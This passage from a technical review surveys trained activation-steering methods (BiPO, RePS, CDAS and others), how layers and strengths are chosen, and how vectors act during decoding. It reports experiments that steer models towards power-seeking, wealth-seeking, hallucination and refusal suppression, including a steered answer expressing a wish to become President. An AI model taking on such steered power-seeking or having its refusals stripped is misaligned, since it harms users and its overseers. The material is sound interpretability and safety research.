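In 2024, Cao and colleagues compared BiPO with two averaging methods, CAA and one that uses free-text pairs. GPT-4 scored the steered responses from 1 to 4 for the target behaviour. In Llama 2 Chat, adding the power-seeking vector raised the average score from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the score to 1.20. For wealth-seeking, adding the vector raised the score from 1.46 to 1.89, and subtracting it lowered the score to 1.25. The effect was smallest for willingness to become less helpful, harmless and honest, where the scores were 1.62 with the vector added, 1.50 unsteered and 1.30 with it subtracted. BiPO produced a wider range of scores than both averaging methods across the personas tested, in Llama 2 and in Mistral 7B.

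For example, when asked whether it would want to become President of the United States, the unsteered model answered that it would not personally aspire to the role. With twice the power-seeking vector added, it answered that it definitely would. With twice the vector subtracted, it declined and called wanting the job a bad idea.

BiPO also affected truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the researchers trained on 327 questions and tested on 409 others. BiPO improved multiple-choice accuracy in both models, while the averaging methods made little difference. On open questions, a vector trained to increase hallucination raised Llama 2's hallucination score from 1.37 to 2.64. When the researchers asked whether NATO was a rock band with members from 30 countries, adding the vector produced an answer that confirmed this and praised the band's "powerful and unifying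 music", while subtracting it produced an answer that corrected the mistake.

These results support the case for training on output, but the vectors may be less specific than their names imply. Adding the power-seeking vector to the wealth-seeking one raised the wealth-seeking score further, from 1.89 to 2.30. Adding the vector for accepting worse goals to the hallucination vector raised the hallucination score from 2.64 to 3.24. Cao and colleagues present this as synergy, but the vectors may instead share a component, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. Optimisation doesn't remove confounds from the pairs. In the question about the gold, for instance, the wealth-seeking answer is also the dishonest one, so a vector trained on many such pairs could encode both traits.

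The side effects looked small. Llama 2 Chat scored 0.459 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and between 0.454 and 0.460 with four persona vectors added or subtracted. With 1,710 questions, these differences are within sampling error. But the test used only α = 1 and α = −1, while the most striking persona examples used twice that strength.

Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 for power-seeking by using DPO to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Rescaling or reversing those weights did not give the graded control that changing α did. The comparison is less informative about which method is stronger overall, because the adapter was trained on two passes through the data and the vector on twenty.

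Other researchers have since used BiPO outside benchmarks, including in a human trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

### RePS: no anchor, and two different aims

BiPO measures every change against the unsteered model. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this limits steering when the desired text is something the model would almost never write, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer to a programming question. They suspect the comparison keeps the steered model too close to its normal behaviour in these cases.

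Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), also changes what the two signs mean. Power-seeking has a natural opposite, since a model can speak against power, but mentioning a bridge does not. A response that leaves out the bridge is just an ordinary answer, so each of their pairs consists of an ordinary response y and a response y_c that incorporates the concept. RePS trains one vector to bring in the concept when added to the hidden state and to leave an ordinary answer when removed from it.

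For the first task, it adds v with a positive strength f and computes

Δ₊ = (β₊ / |y_c|) log π(y_c | x; fv) − (1 / |y|) log π(y | x; fv)

The lengths |y_c| and |y|, in tokens, stop long responses from dominating. The weight β₊ is the unsteered log probability of y minus that of y_c, or 1 if the difference is smaller than 1. If the ordinary response starts at −60 and the bridge response at −100, β₊ is 40, so training concentrates on making the bridge response more probable. The loss is "reference-free" in that it no longer measures the steered probabilities relative to the unsteered model's, but β₊ still depends on the unsteered model.

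For the second task, RePS removes the part of the hidden state that lies along v:

h' = h − ( max(h · v, 0) / ‖v‖² ) v

As a toy example, let v be (1, 0). A hidden state of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), while (−3, 2) stays as it is because it contains nothing in the positive direction to remove. BiPO would subtract v from both, giving (2, 2) and (−4, 2). A second margin, Δ₋, then rewards the ordinary response over the one with the concept. It has the same form as Δ₊ with the two responses exchanged and a weight β₋ defined in the corresponding way. The full loss is

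L = −E[ log σ(Δ₊) + log σ(Δ₋) ]

Wu and colleagues, however, tested suppression by applying the vector with a negative strength instead of using this removal formula. Their results therefore show that the trained vector can be subtracted, but do not test the removal operation used in training.

RePS also samples f at random during training, from 2 to 20 for the Gemma 2 models, so that v works at many strengths. Wu and colleagues found that without this sampling, results varied much more between training runs.

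On AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2 on hundreds of such concepts, RePS vectors scored 0.61 to 0.89 in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, while BiPO vectors scored 0.17 to 0.22. The reference model alone can't explain this gap. BiPO was trained at a fixed strength of 1, without the random sampling, and every learning rate in the search was at least 80 times the one Cao and colleagues had used. They had also tested BiPO on attitudes and truthfulness, rather than on unrelated topics like those in AxBench.

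*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) loosens BiPO's symmetry in a different way. It steers a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model between accuracy on basic judgements and accuracy on harder reasoning about driving videos. It trains a shared vector u and a direction d, instead of one vector used with both signs, and adds u + λd with λ between −1 and 1. The shared vector can hold changes that help at both ends of this range, but λ = 0 no longer gives the unsteered model because u is still added.

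### Training fewer entries

BiPO usually changes every number in the hidden state. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, propose that only some of those numbers carry a given behaviour, and that changing the rest causes side effects. Their method, CAS-BiPO, trains a mask m together with the vector and adds

α (m ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. During training, each entry of m lies between 0 and 1. Afterwards, a threshold sets each entry to 0 or 1, so v changes only some entries of the hidden state.

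The loss is BiPO's plus a penalty on the size of the mask. The penalty grows when too few mask entries are near zero and shrinks when too many are. For example, if the target is 80% of entries near zero and only 50% are, the penalty is about 4.5 times its base value.

In 7-billion-parameter models, the masked vectors steered almost as well as full ones. With α = 2, the power-seeking score was 2.86 to 2.87, compared with 2.94 for BiPO, and the wealth-seeking score was 3.96, compared with 3.98. Subtracting the vectors worked better with the mask, lowering the wealth-seeking score to between 1.12 and 1.14, compared with 1.40 for BiPO.

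It is less clear whether the method finds the entries responsible for a behaviour, or controls how many entries the mask uses. Doan and colleagues describe the masks as using 10 to 30% of the entries. But in their comparison of penalties, targets of 70, 80 and 90% zeros produced masks with 66, 68 and 68% zeros, leaving about a third of the entries in use each time. This may be because the formula multiplies the penalty by the same random sign that decides whether v is added or subtracted. The penalty therefore pushes the mask to shrink in half of the updates and to grow in the other half, and the two effects nearly cancel on average.

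Their main evidence for the mask is that 26.7% of the entries accounted for 94.3% of the change in activations one layer later. But the residual stream carries forward whatever is added to it, so if v changes only certain entries at layer 15, most of the difference at layer 16 will be in the same entries, whether or not they relate to power-seeking.

In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) look for sparsity in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. They train v in this feature space with a BiPO-style loss and translate the result back into a hidden state. Feature space is a more natural place to look for sparsity than the hidden state's own entries if, as the superposition hypothesis holds, features don't line up with single entries. On questions about cultural norms, YaPO's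 loss fell below 0.1 within 150 updates, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. The method needs an autoencoder trained for the model and layer being steered.

### Matching what the model would do anyway

A preference loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can keep widening the margin after the behaviour has appeared. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* that strong objectives of this kind overfit. They think such training imposes outside preferences on the model instead of finding the features it already uses, and can produce repetitive or unnatural text. For example, one response steered with RePS began "Here Are the Facts : Here are Some Facts to Regard" and then started over.

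Their method, CDAS, replaces the preferred response with a different target, which is the model's own behaviour when a prompt contains the concept. It runs the model on a prompt with the concept, x_c, and reads how far the hidden state lies along a learned direction w. Call this value a. It then runs the model on the matching prompt without the concept and changes the hidden state to

h' = h + (a − w · h) w

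If w has length 1, this sets the hidden state's value along w to a. With w = (1, 0), h = (3, 2) and a = 5, the result is (5, 2). The strength comes from the model's own activations, so it should stay within the range the later layers normally receive.

Training adjusts w so that the changed run gives the same next-token probabilities as the natural run on x_c. CDAS compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary, at every token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and changing w further then cannot reduce it. For the second half of the loss, CDAS does the reverse, putting the value from the prompt without the concept into the run with the concept.

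The clearest advantage of CDAS was that it had smaller side effects. Bao and colleagues trained vectors to control refusal and used them to suppress it. RePS lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B by about 36 points and that of Llama 3.1 70B by about 20, while CDAS changed both scores by 0.2 points or less. CDAS also suppressed refusal more often in these two models, but in the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini it scored 30 out of 100, compared with 84 for RePS.

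On AxBench, CDAS scored higher than RePS in one of four settings, about the same in another and lower in the other two. It reached those scores only after the researchers tuned the steering strength. With a strength of 1 it scored between 0.12 and 0.24, so sampling strengths from the model's activations during training did not remove the need to choose one afterwards. A vector trained to match the model's natural behaviour is also limited to learning behaviours that the model can show when prompted.

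### When training is worth the cost

Bounhar and colleagues provide the most useful direct comparison with averaging. They tested whether the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 could answer according to a particular country's norms, in languages including Portuguese and Arabic. The model either chose an answer from a list or wrote its own, and a judge scored the written answers from 0 to 10.

| Task | Unsteered | CAA | BiPO | YaPO |
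|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, multiple choice | 24.1% | 41.0% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
| Arabic, multiple choice | 19.3% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Portuguese, written answers | 5.49 | 2.60 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic, written answers | 3.00 | 2.10 | 3.10 | 3.27 |

In Portuguese, CAA was far better than BiPO at choosing an option but seriously damaged written answers. This fits Cao and colleagues' observation that a vector can favour the right letter without producing the right text. Averaging doesn't necessarily ruin writing, though. Bounhar and colleagues found that CAA often collapsed when the strength rose above a narrow range, so a weaker setting might have done less harm. CAA also had the highest average score on four other behaviours, including hallucination and wealth-seeking, with 1.90 against 1.68 for BiPO.

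Trained vectors also did not always beat the difference in means on AxBench. The difference in means scored higher than BiPO in three of the four Gemma 2 settings, but well below RePS in all four. A trained vector can be worse than a difference in means if the objective or its settings don't suit the task.

Training one vector takes a modest amount of compute. Doan and colleagues needed about two hours on one graphics card for each behaviour. Tuning can take much more. Wu and colleagues did about 1,000 training runs to choose their settings, although they tuned on just three concepts and reused the settings for the rest. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses DPO to train one adapter on thousands of concepts, so a new concept needs no training of its own.

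The choice of objective can also depend on the available data. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that preference objectives need both responses in every pair. A researcher who has only examples of the wanted behaviour can still train v to make those examples more probable, as in ordinary language-model training.

It therefore makes sense to compute an averaged vector first and try it on free text at several strengths. Training is worth the extra work if the averaged vector changes the model's choices but not its writing, if subtracting the vector has to work as well as adding it, or if many people will use it. The same trial should include prompting. When Turner and Kurzeja applied BiPO to Google's commercial model Gemini 1.5, the vectors first raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10%. An updated version of the model responded much better to prompts, BiPO no longer beat prompting,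 and the project ended.

A trained vector is harder to use than an average for learning what a model represents. An average is computed from activations that occurred while the model was reading, but optimisation can produce any direction that widens the margin, including one that the model never uses without steering.

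## Choosing the layer and the strength

Averaging and training both produce a vector for one particular layer. The researcher still has to choose the layer at which to steer and the strength α, because the preference pairs don't determine either one.

### Why each layer needs its own vector

An added vector stays in the residual stream, but a vector that works well at one layer may not work as well at another. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an added vector as it passes through the network. They trained vectors for Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each at a single layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. These vectors encode ways of solving problems rather than preferences, but they are added to the network in the same way.

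Vectors at most layers improved the score. One possible reason was that an early vector turns into the later layer's own vector as it passes through the layers between them. To check, the researchers ran each model with and without the vector s_i at layer i, and subtracted the hidden states at a later layer ℓ:

shift = h(ℓ) with s_i − h(ℓ) without s_i

In the Qwen model, the shift kept a common direction across tokens. Its cosine similarity with the average shift was at least 0.8 one layer later and stayed above 0.3 throughout. But it was nearly orthogonal to s_ℓ, the vector trained at the layer it had reached, as two unrelated directions usually are in a space with thousands of dimensions.

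Orthogonal vectors can still cause the same behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original ones. Neither performed as well as the original, and the researchers conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. The effects do converge at the end of the network, where the average shifts from any two earlier layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, so the vectors seem to change the output in similar ways.

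The last layer's vector was the exception, with a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. No layers follow it, so it acts directly on the logits. In Qwen, it mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt without steering raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

### Sweeping the layers

The standard way to choose a layer is to sweep through them, adding each layer's vector at that layer and measuring the behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* does this for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It first adds and subtracts the vector at each layer with a strength of 1, and finds the layer where the two runs differ most in the probability of the target answer. It then tries nine strengths, from −2 to 2, at the nine layers centred on that one. It chooses the layer with the largest sum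 of the best increase and the best decrease, which favours layers that work in both directions.

The sweep selected layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, all of which have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5, which has 28, it selected layers 17 to 19, about two-thirds of the way through. A layer number that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another. Trained vectors show a similar pattern. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* searched layers 9 to 41 of the 80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and chose layer 31.

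The usual explanation is that early layers mostly process low-level features and do not yet represent the behaviour, while late layers have few layers after them to work the change into coherent text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), for example, steering towards more complex thinking at layer 5 changed the content of the output coherently, but steering at deep layers often made the text unstable, even though a probe still detected the intended shift.

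Single-word facts are an exception to the middle-layer rule. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from "London" towards "Paris". The vector had no effect at layer 13 of 26, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Billa predicts which layer to steer with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into logits as if it came from the last layer. The test picks the layer where the correct token most often has the highest logit. Steering at that layer gave at least 99.7% of the best achievable effect for four of five kinds of question. For geography, the test picked layer 25 instead of layer 22, and steering there gave only 0.1% of the best effect. The test takes about a thirtieth as much computation as a full sweep of a 32-layer model, but it works only when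 the answer is a single token. Measuring success by that token's probability also favours layers near the output. For refusal, which has no single answer token, Billa found that the middle layer worked.

### Reading a preference and changing it

Many researchers choose the layer where a probe is most accurate, because they can test a probe without generating steered text. But steering works only if the later layers use the information the probe detects and can still respond when it is changed. In Billa's experiments on Gemma 2, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

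In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer, they compared how accurately a probe identified an emotion with how much adding that emotion's vector changed the emotional tone of the output.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
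| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The best reading layer in Qwen is layer 27, which is the last one because the layers are numbered from 0. Adding a "joy" vector there raised the estimated probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random vector did. Adding it at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much. Wang and colleagues emphasise a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares steering layer 27 alone with steering four layers together, so it isn't a fair comparison of single layers.

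They explain the gap by when the model settles on its words. According to the logit lens, the emotion word typically entered the top 50 candidates in Qwen at layer 23. At layer 19 or 20 the emotion was already represented but the wording could still change, and by layer 27 it was too late. They turned this into a formula:

effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

Here θ is the accuracy a layer must exceed, and τ is the number of later layers that must remain. The formula located the steering peak exactly in Qwen and within one layer in Phi-4, but missed it by nine layers in MiniCPM. The researchers fitted θ and τ separately to each model, so the two successes are weak evidence for the formula. The failure is more informative, because fitting both values still did not give the right layer.

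Probe accuracy is still a rough guide, since its correlation with the steering effect across layers was between 0.36 and 0.55. The researchers also trained the Qwen probe on audio or images before testing it on text, so its peak may differ from that of an ordinary text probe. But reading and steering can work best in the same place. For a preference vector in Gemma 3 27B, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found the strongest signal and the largest steering effects at the same token positions.

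It is safer to choose the layer for detecting a behaviour separately from the layers for steering it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects one layer for detection and a block of five neighbouring layers for steering, because the causal effect is spread across several layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer with high probe accuracy faded after a few layers and left behaviour unchanged, but when steering was applied across a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. However, the steering vector in that experiment consisted of probe weights, so the single-layer failure may have been due to the vector as much as the layer.

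Some methods avoid a sweep by scoring layers from activations already collected. *Selective Steering* (2026) steers only at layers where the average activations for the two classes point in opposing directions. *TopoSteer* (2026) ranks layers by the geometry of the activation differences. Both rules rely on what can be read from the activations rather than on the effects of steering, so their choices are worth checking with a short steering trial.

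### Putting strength on a common scale

A strength of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the steering vector and the norm (length) of the hidden states it changes. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that these norms grow exponentially with depth, and at different rates even within one model family. If the norm is 100 at one layer and 300 at another, a scaled vector of length 30 is 30% as long as the first hidden state but only 10% as long as the second.

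One solution is to express the push as a fraction c of the norm:

h' = h + c ‖h‖ v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses this formula and tries values of c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses the norm for the layer to compare models of different sizes.

Another solution is to measure strength in multiples of the gap between the two classes' average activations. An unscaled difference in means already has this length. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) illustrates the advantage with figures from a vision-language model. The activation norms at the model's steering layers were about 244 to 391, but the gaps were only 33 to 59. A push equal to the full norm would have been about seven times the gap and would have produced degenerate text. One gap in that model corresponds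 to a c of about 0.14.

The choice of scale can make similar settings look very different. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined vectors scaled to length 1, using strengths of 30 and 58 at layers 16 and 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, but 4 and 8 at the same layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each strength was twice the average length of the unscaled vectors at that layer, so all four would be 2 if strength were measured in units of that length.

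Scaling by the norm or by the gap doesn't guarantee equal effects. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its coefficients by the norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients gave a push 2.5 times as long at layer 24, where the text lost coherence. Scaling by the gap is unreliable when a confound in the pairs makes the gap longer. It also doesn't suit trained vectors, whose length depends on the training. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports both the raw α and the push as a fraction of the average norm, so readers can compare its settings with those of other studies.

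### A worked tuning procedure

Subbiah and colleagues needed settings for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the vectors with the persona-vector recipe and left them unscaled, so their strengths count gaps. They tuned each vector as follows:

1. Take layers 16 and 20, which earlier work suggested, and try strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at each.
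2. For each of the ten settings, generate responses to five randomly chosen questions. A judge model scores them from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.
3. Discard settings with an average coherence below 75. The remaining setting with the highest trait score becomes the anchor.
4. At the anchor's layer, try strengths in steps of 0.1, from 0.5 below the anchor to 0.5 above it, and choose by the same rule.
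5. Stop early if any setting reaches a trait score of 90 with a coherence of at least 75.

Suppose the first search gives these invented scores:

| Strength | Layer 16: trait | Layer 16: coherence | Layer 20: trait | Layer 20: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95 | 12 | 96 |
| 2 | 48 | 90 | 30 | 93 |
| 3 | 71 | 81 | 52 | 88 |
| 4 | 84 | 62 | 66 | 79 |
| 5 | 88 | 35 | 74 | 68 |

Layer 16 with a strength of 5 has the highest trait score, but its text is incoherent, so the anchor is layer 16 with a strength of 3. The second search covers strengths from 2.5 to 3.5. If 3.2 scores 76 for the trait and 77 for coherence, and every higher strength scores below 75 for coherence, the final setting is likely to be 3.2. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that the effect tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Finer steps can help because a small change in strength makes a large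 difference on the steep part of that curve.

The procedure needs only about 100 responses per trait if the model answers each question once. But five questions are too few to reliably distinguish a strength of 3.1 from 3.2, and the best score among about 20 settings will be partly due to luck. The questions also come from the set used to build the vector. When Subbiah and colleagues tested the tuned vectors on summaries and emails, the model expressed many of the traits less strongly.

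*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* first tested relationship-seeking vectors at strengths from −20 to 20. It used automatic measures to narrow the range to between −2 and 2, then collected 1.2 million judge scores and chose the vector with the best balance between effect and loss of coherence. It later limited the strength to between −1 and 1 because benchmark scores fell more at 1.5.

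A coherence score can miss this kind of damage, since a fluent answer may be wrong. *How Far Can You Steer?* therefore fixes the layer and then picks the strength with the largest effect that keeps losses on three benchmarks within a set limit, allowing for sampling error. With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice was not to steer in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. With a limit of three points, this was true of only one combination. Of the other 55, 40 still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions.

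### When the best layer depends on the input

All these procedures choose one layer for every prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, constructed a tiny model in which no single layer suits every input. It has four possible inputs, and its first layer represents each as two numbers. The second layer replaces any negative number with zero, giving (a, b), and the third computes logits. With their parameters, the score for the target behaviour simplifies to

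u = 2a − 1 − 0.75 [ b − max(b − 4, 0) − max(b − 12, 0) ]

Raising a always helps. Raising b lowers the score until b reaches 4, makes no difference from 4 to 12, and raises the score after that. The difference in means is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. Adding these vectors gives the following scores:

| Input | Numbers at layer 1 | Unsteered score | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
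|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| t₂ | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| t₃ | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| t₄ | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For t₁ and t₃, the −6 at layer 1 does no harm, because the second number is already negative and becomes zero anyway. The +4 at layer 2 raises b from 0 to 4, which lowers the score. For t₂ and t₄, b starts at 16, so lowering it by 6 reduces the score and raising it by 4 improves it. For every input, steering at the wrong layer is worse than not steering. The example proves that this can happen, but its scoring rule is artificial, so it doesn't show how often it happens in real models.

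Gadgil and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured steerability, how steeply the log probability of the target answer, relative to its opposite, rises with the steering strength α. Steering at the best layer for each question instead of the best fixed layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are an upper limit because the researchers chose each layer after seeing the results.

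W2S must select a layer for each prompt in advance. An embedding model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a small neural network predicts the best layer from that list. To create the training data, the researchers tested every layer on each training question and recorded the layer with the highest steerability. Training the network takes less than a minute, and each new prompt takes less than a second of extra processing.

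With CAA vectors, W2S raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen. Steering worked in the intended direction on 85% of questions in both models, up from 75% in Llama and 83% in Qwen. W2S also helped with vectors that varied with the input, with prompts changed to encourage or discourage the behaviour, and in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

W2S improves steerability, but the gains fall well short of the upper limit, and Gadgil and colleagues describe the predictor's accuracy as moderate. On open-ended safety questions, W2S raised Llama's steerability to 0.86 from −0.05 at the fixed layer, where the vector had almost no effect. Steerability is based on the probabilities of responses, so it does not measure how much safer a reader would find the text. W2S is most useful when a fixed layer works for many prompts but fails or backfires on a sizeable minority.

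### Signs of a bad choice

The clearest sign of a bad layer is that the behaviour doesn't change at any strength that leaves the text readable, or changes no more than it does with a random vector of the same length. More strength will only damage the text, so it is better to try another layer. If every layer fails, the problem is probably the vector itself.

An effect that appears only on the tuning prompts suggests that the search has overfitted. Researchers can check for this by holding the chosen layer and strength constant and testing them on new prompts from the task the model will perform. If they adjust the settings after seeing the results, those prompts become tuning prompts too, and the next test must use new ones.

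Repetition usually means that the strength is too high or the layer too late. A related failure is a response that fails to stop. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared 288 sets of three responses, one each with the vector subtracted, absent and added. Twelve sets, all from Llama 3.1, contained a response that was still running after 4,096 tokens. The settings used for these sets had met the three-point limit during tuning, but none of the tuning tests involved free writing.

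## Applying the vector while the model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, so a steering vector can act many times during a single reply, and its effect on early tokens also influences later ones. The result depends on which tokens receive the vector and whether they all get the same adjustment or one that varies with each token's hidden state.

### One decoding step

Suppose a researcher steers at the output of layer L, and the text so far ends in "was". The next step goes like this:

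1. Layers 1 to L process "was" as usual and produce its hidden state h.
2. The software running the model replaces h with h + αv.
3. The remaining layers read the shifted state and add their own updates to it.
4. The model converts the final state into logits and then probabilities, and picks a token, such as "excellent".
5. "Excellent" becomes the input to the next step, which starts again at layer 1.

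Adding the vector takes almost no time. On Llama 3.3 70B, Herbster and colleagues measured 60.6 milliseconds per token with a fixed vector and 60.9 without one, a difference within measurement noise.

The vector also reaches later tokens through attention. In every layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from its hidden state. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, give the standard formula:

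Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √D ) V

Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far. A softmax turns the results into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

The layers after L compute their keys and values from the shifted hidden state, so their cached entries include the effect of steering. Switching the vector off halfway through a reply leaves those entries unchanged. Steering does not directly change the cached entries in layers 1 to L, because the vector is added only after those layers have processed a token. It affects them only through the text, since every layer processes the words the model has written, such as "excellent" instead of "terrible".

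### The sign reversal in numbers

The toy vector from the averaging example, v = (1.5, −0.5, 0), shows how one vector can push both ways. Suppose we add it at the last layer, where the hidden state is h = (0.2, 1, 0), and the vocabulary has only two tokens. "Yes" has the output vector (1, 0, 0) and "no" has (0, 1, 0). The logits are then 0.2 + 1.5α for "yes" and 1 − 0.5α for "no", and the log-odds of "yes" are the difference:

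log-odds = −0.8 + 2α

| α | Steered state | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (−0.55, 1.25, 0) | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| 0 | (0.2, 1, 0) | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | (0.95, 0.75, 0) | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | (1.7, 0.5, 0) | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The slope of 2 is the dot product of v with the difference between the two output vectors. Adding half the vector raises the log-odds by as much as subtracting half lowers them. But the probability rises by 0.24 and falls by only 0.17, because the logistic function flattens as it approaches 0.

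The effect is exactly proportional to α only when we add the vector at the last layer. If we add it earlier, the remaining layers respond nonlinearly, so doubling α may not double the effect.

In most real models the line bends even at the last layer, because a normalisation step comes before the logits. As *Angular Steering* describes it, this step rescales the hidden state to a length of √d, where d is the number of entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. If we leave out the constants, the toy model's log-odds become

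log-odds = √3 (−0.8 + 2α) / ‖h + αv‖

At α = 1 this gives 1.17, close to the 1.2 in the table. At α = 5 it gives 2.03 instead of 9.2, and no positive α can raise the value above 2.19, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. As α grows, the rescaled state approaches the direction of v regardless of h, so it loses the information h contained about the prompt.

### Prompt tokens, generated tokens or both

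Adding the vector to the prompt's tokens changes how later layers represent the prompt, and the cache preserves this change throughout the reply. Adding it only to generated tokens changes their representations but not the cached prompt. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last prompt token, so steering only generated tokens doesn't affect that first prediction. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) therefore includes the last prompt token when it steers during decoding.

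The safe strength depends heavily on this choice. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, looked for the smallest multiplier at which most outputs began to break down:

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 3 | 3 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |

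A strength found safe for generated tokens could therefore ruin the output if applied to the whole prompt. The replies in this test were at most 32 tokens long, so the limits for generated tokens may be too high for longer text. The table shows only where the text fails, not how much the behaviour changes before that point.

Herbster and colleagues compared how behaviour changed when they added a vector to every token and when they added it only to generated tokens. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt with instructions to deflect questions about its own mistake, which lowered its honesty score to 24 out of 100. Adding the honesty vector to every token raised the score to 75, while adding it only to generated tokens, at the same layer and strength, raised it to 38. Coherence was 89 in the first case and 91 in the second. With a compassion vector and a prompt for dismissive replies, the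 compassion score rose from 25 to 78 when every token was steered and to 62 when only generated tokens were. Qwen3.6 27B showed the same pattern.

Their explanation is that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins. If so, the advantage may be smaller when nothing in the prompt opposes the vector.

It is also possible to steer through the cache alone. After the model has processed the prompt, Belitsky and colleagues change the stored key K and value V of its final token once, in every layer:

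K' = K + c_K S_K,  V' = V + c_V S_V

S_K and S_V are the differences in means between prompts whose examples include worked reasoning and prompts whose examples give only answers. The constants c_K and c_V set the steering strength. Belitsky and colleagues argue that changing the cache once avoids the compounding effect of steering every new token. Among six models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters, cache steering beat ordinary activation steering in five on a set of science questions, but in only three on school mathematics.

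The cache is a bigger concern in long conversations, because the model keeps attending to states that earlier steering shifted. *Improving Activation Steering* calls this KV-cache contamination and attributes a gradual loss of coherence to it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested it by steering Qwen3 8B towards five concepts over 20 turns without clearing the cache. With CAA vectors, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model began to repeat itself.

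The cache may not cause all of that decline. When a system prompt asked for the concept instead, the share also fell, from 91% to 71%. Repetitive text also tends to lead to more repetition, whatever the cache contains. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) removes the cache from the comparison by having the model reprocess the whole transcript at every turn. Under these conditions, steering tuned in ordinary chat still affected models acting as tool-using agents, but with a different strength.

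### Measuring preference and utility separately

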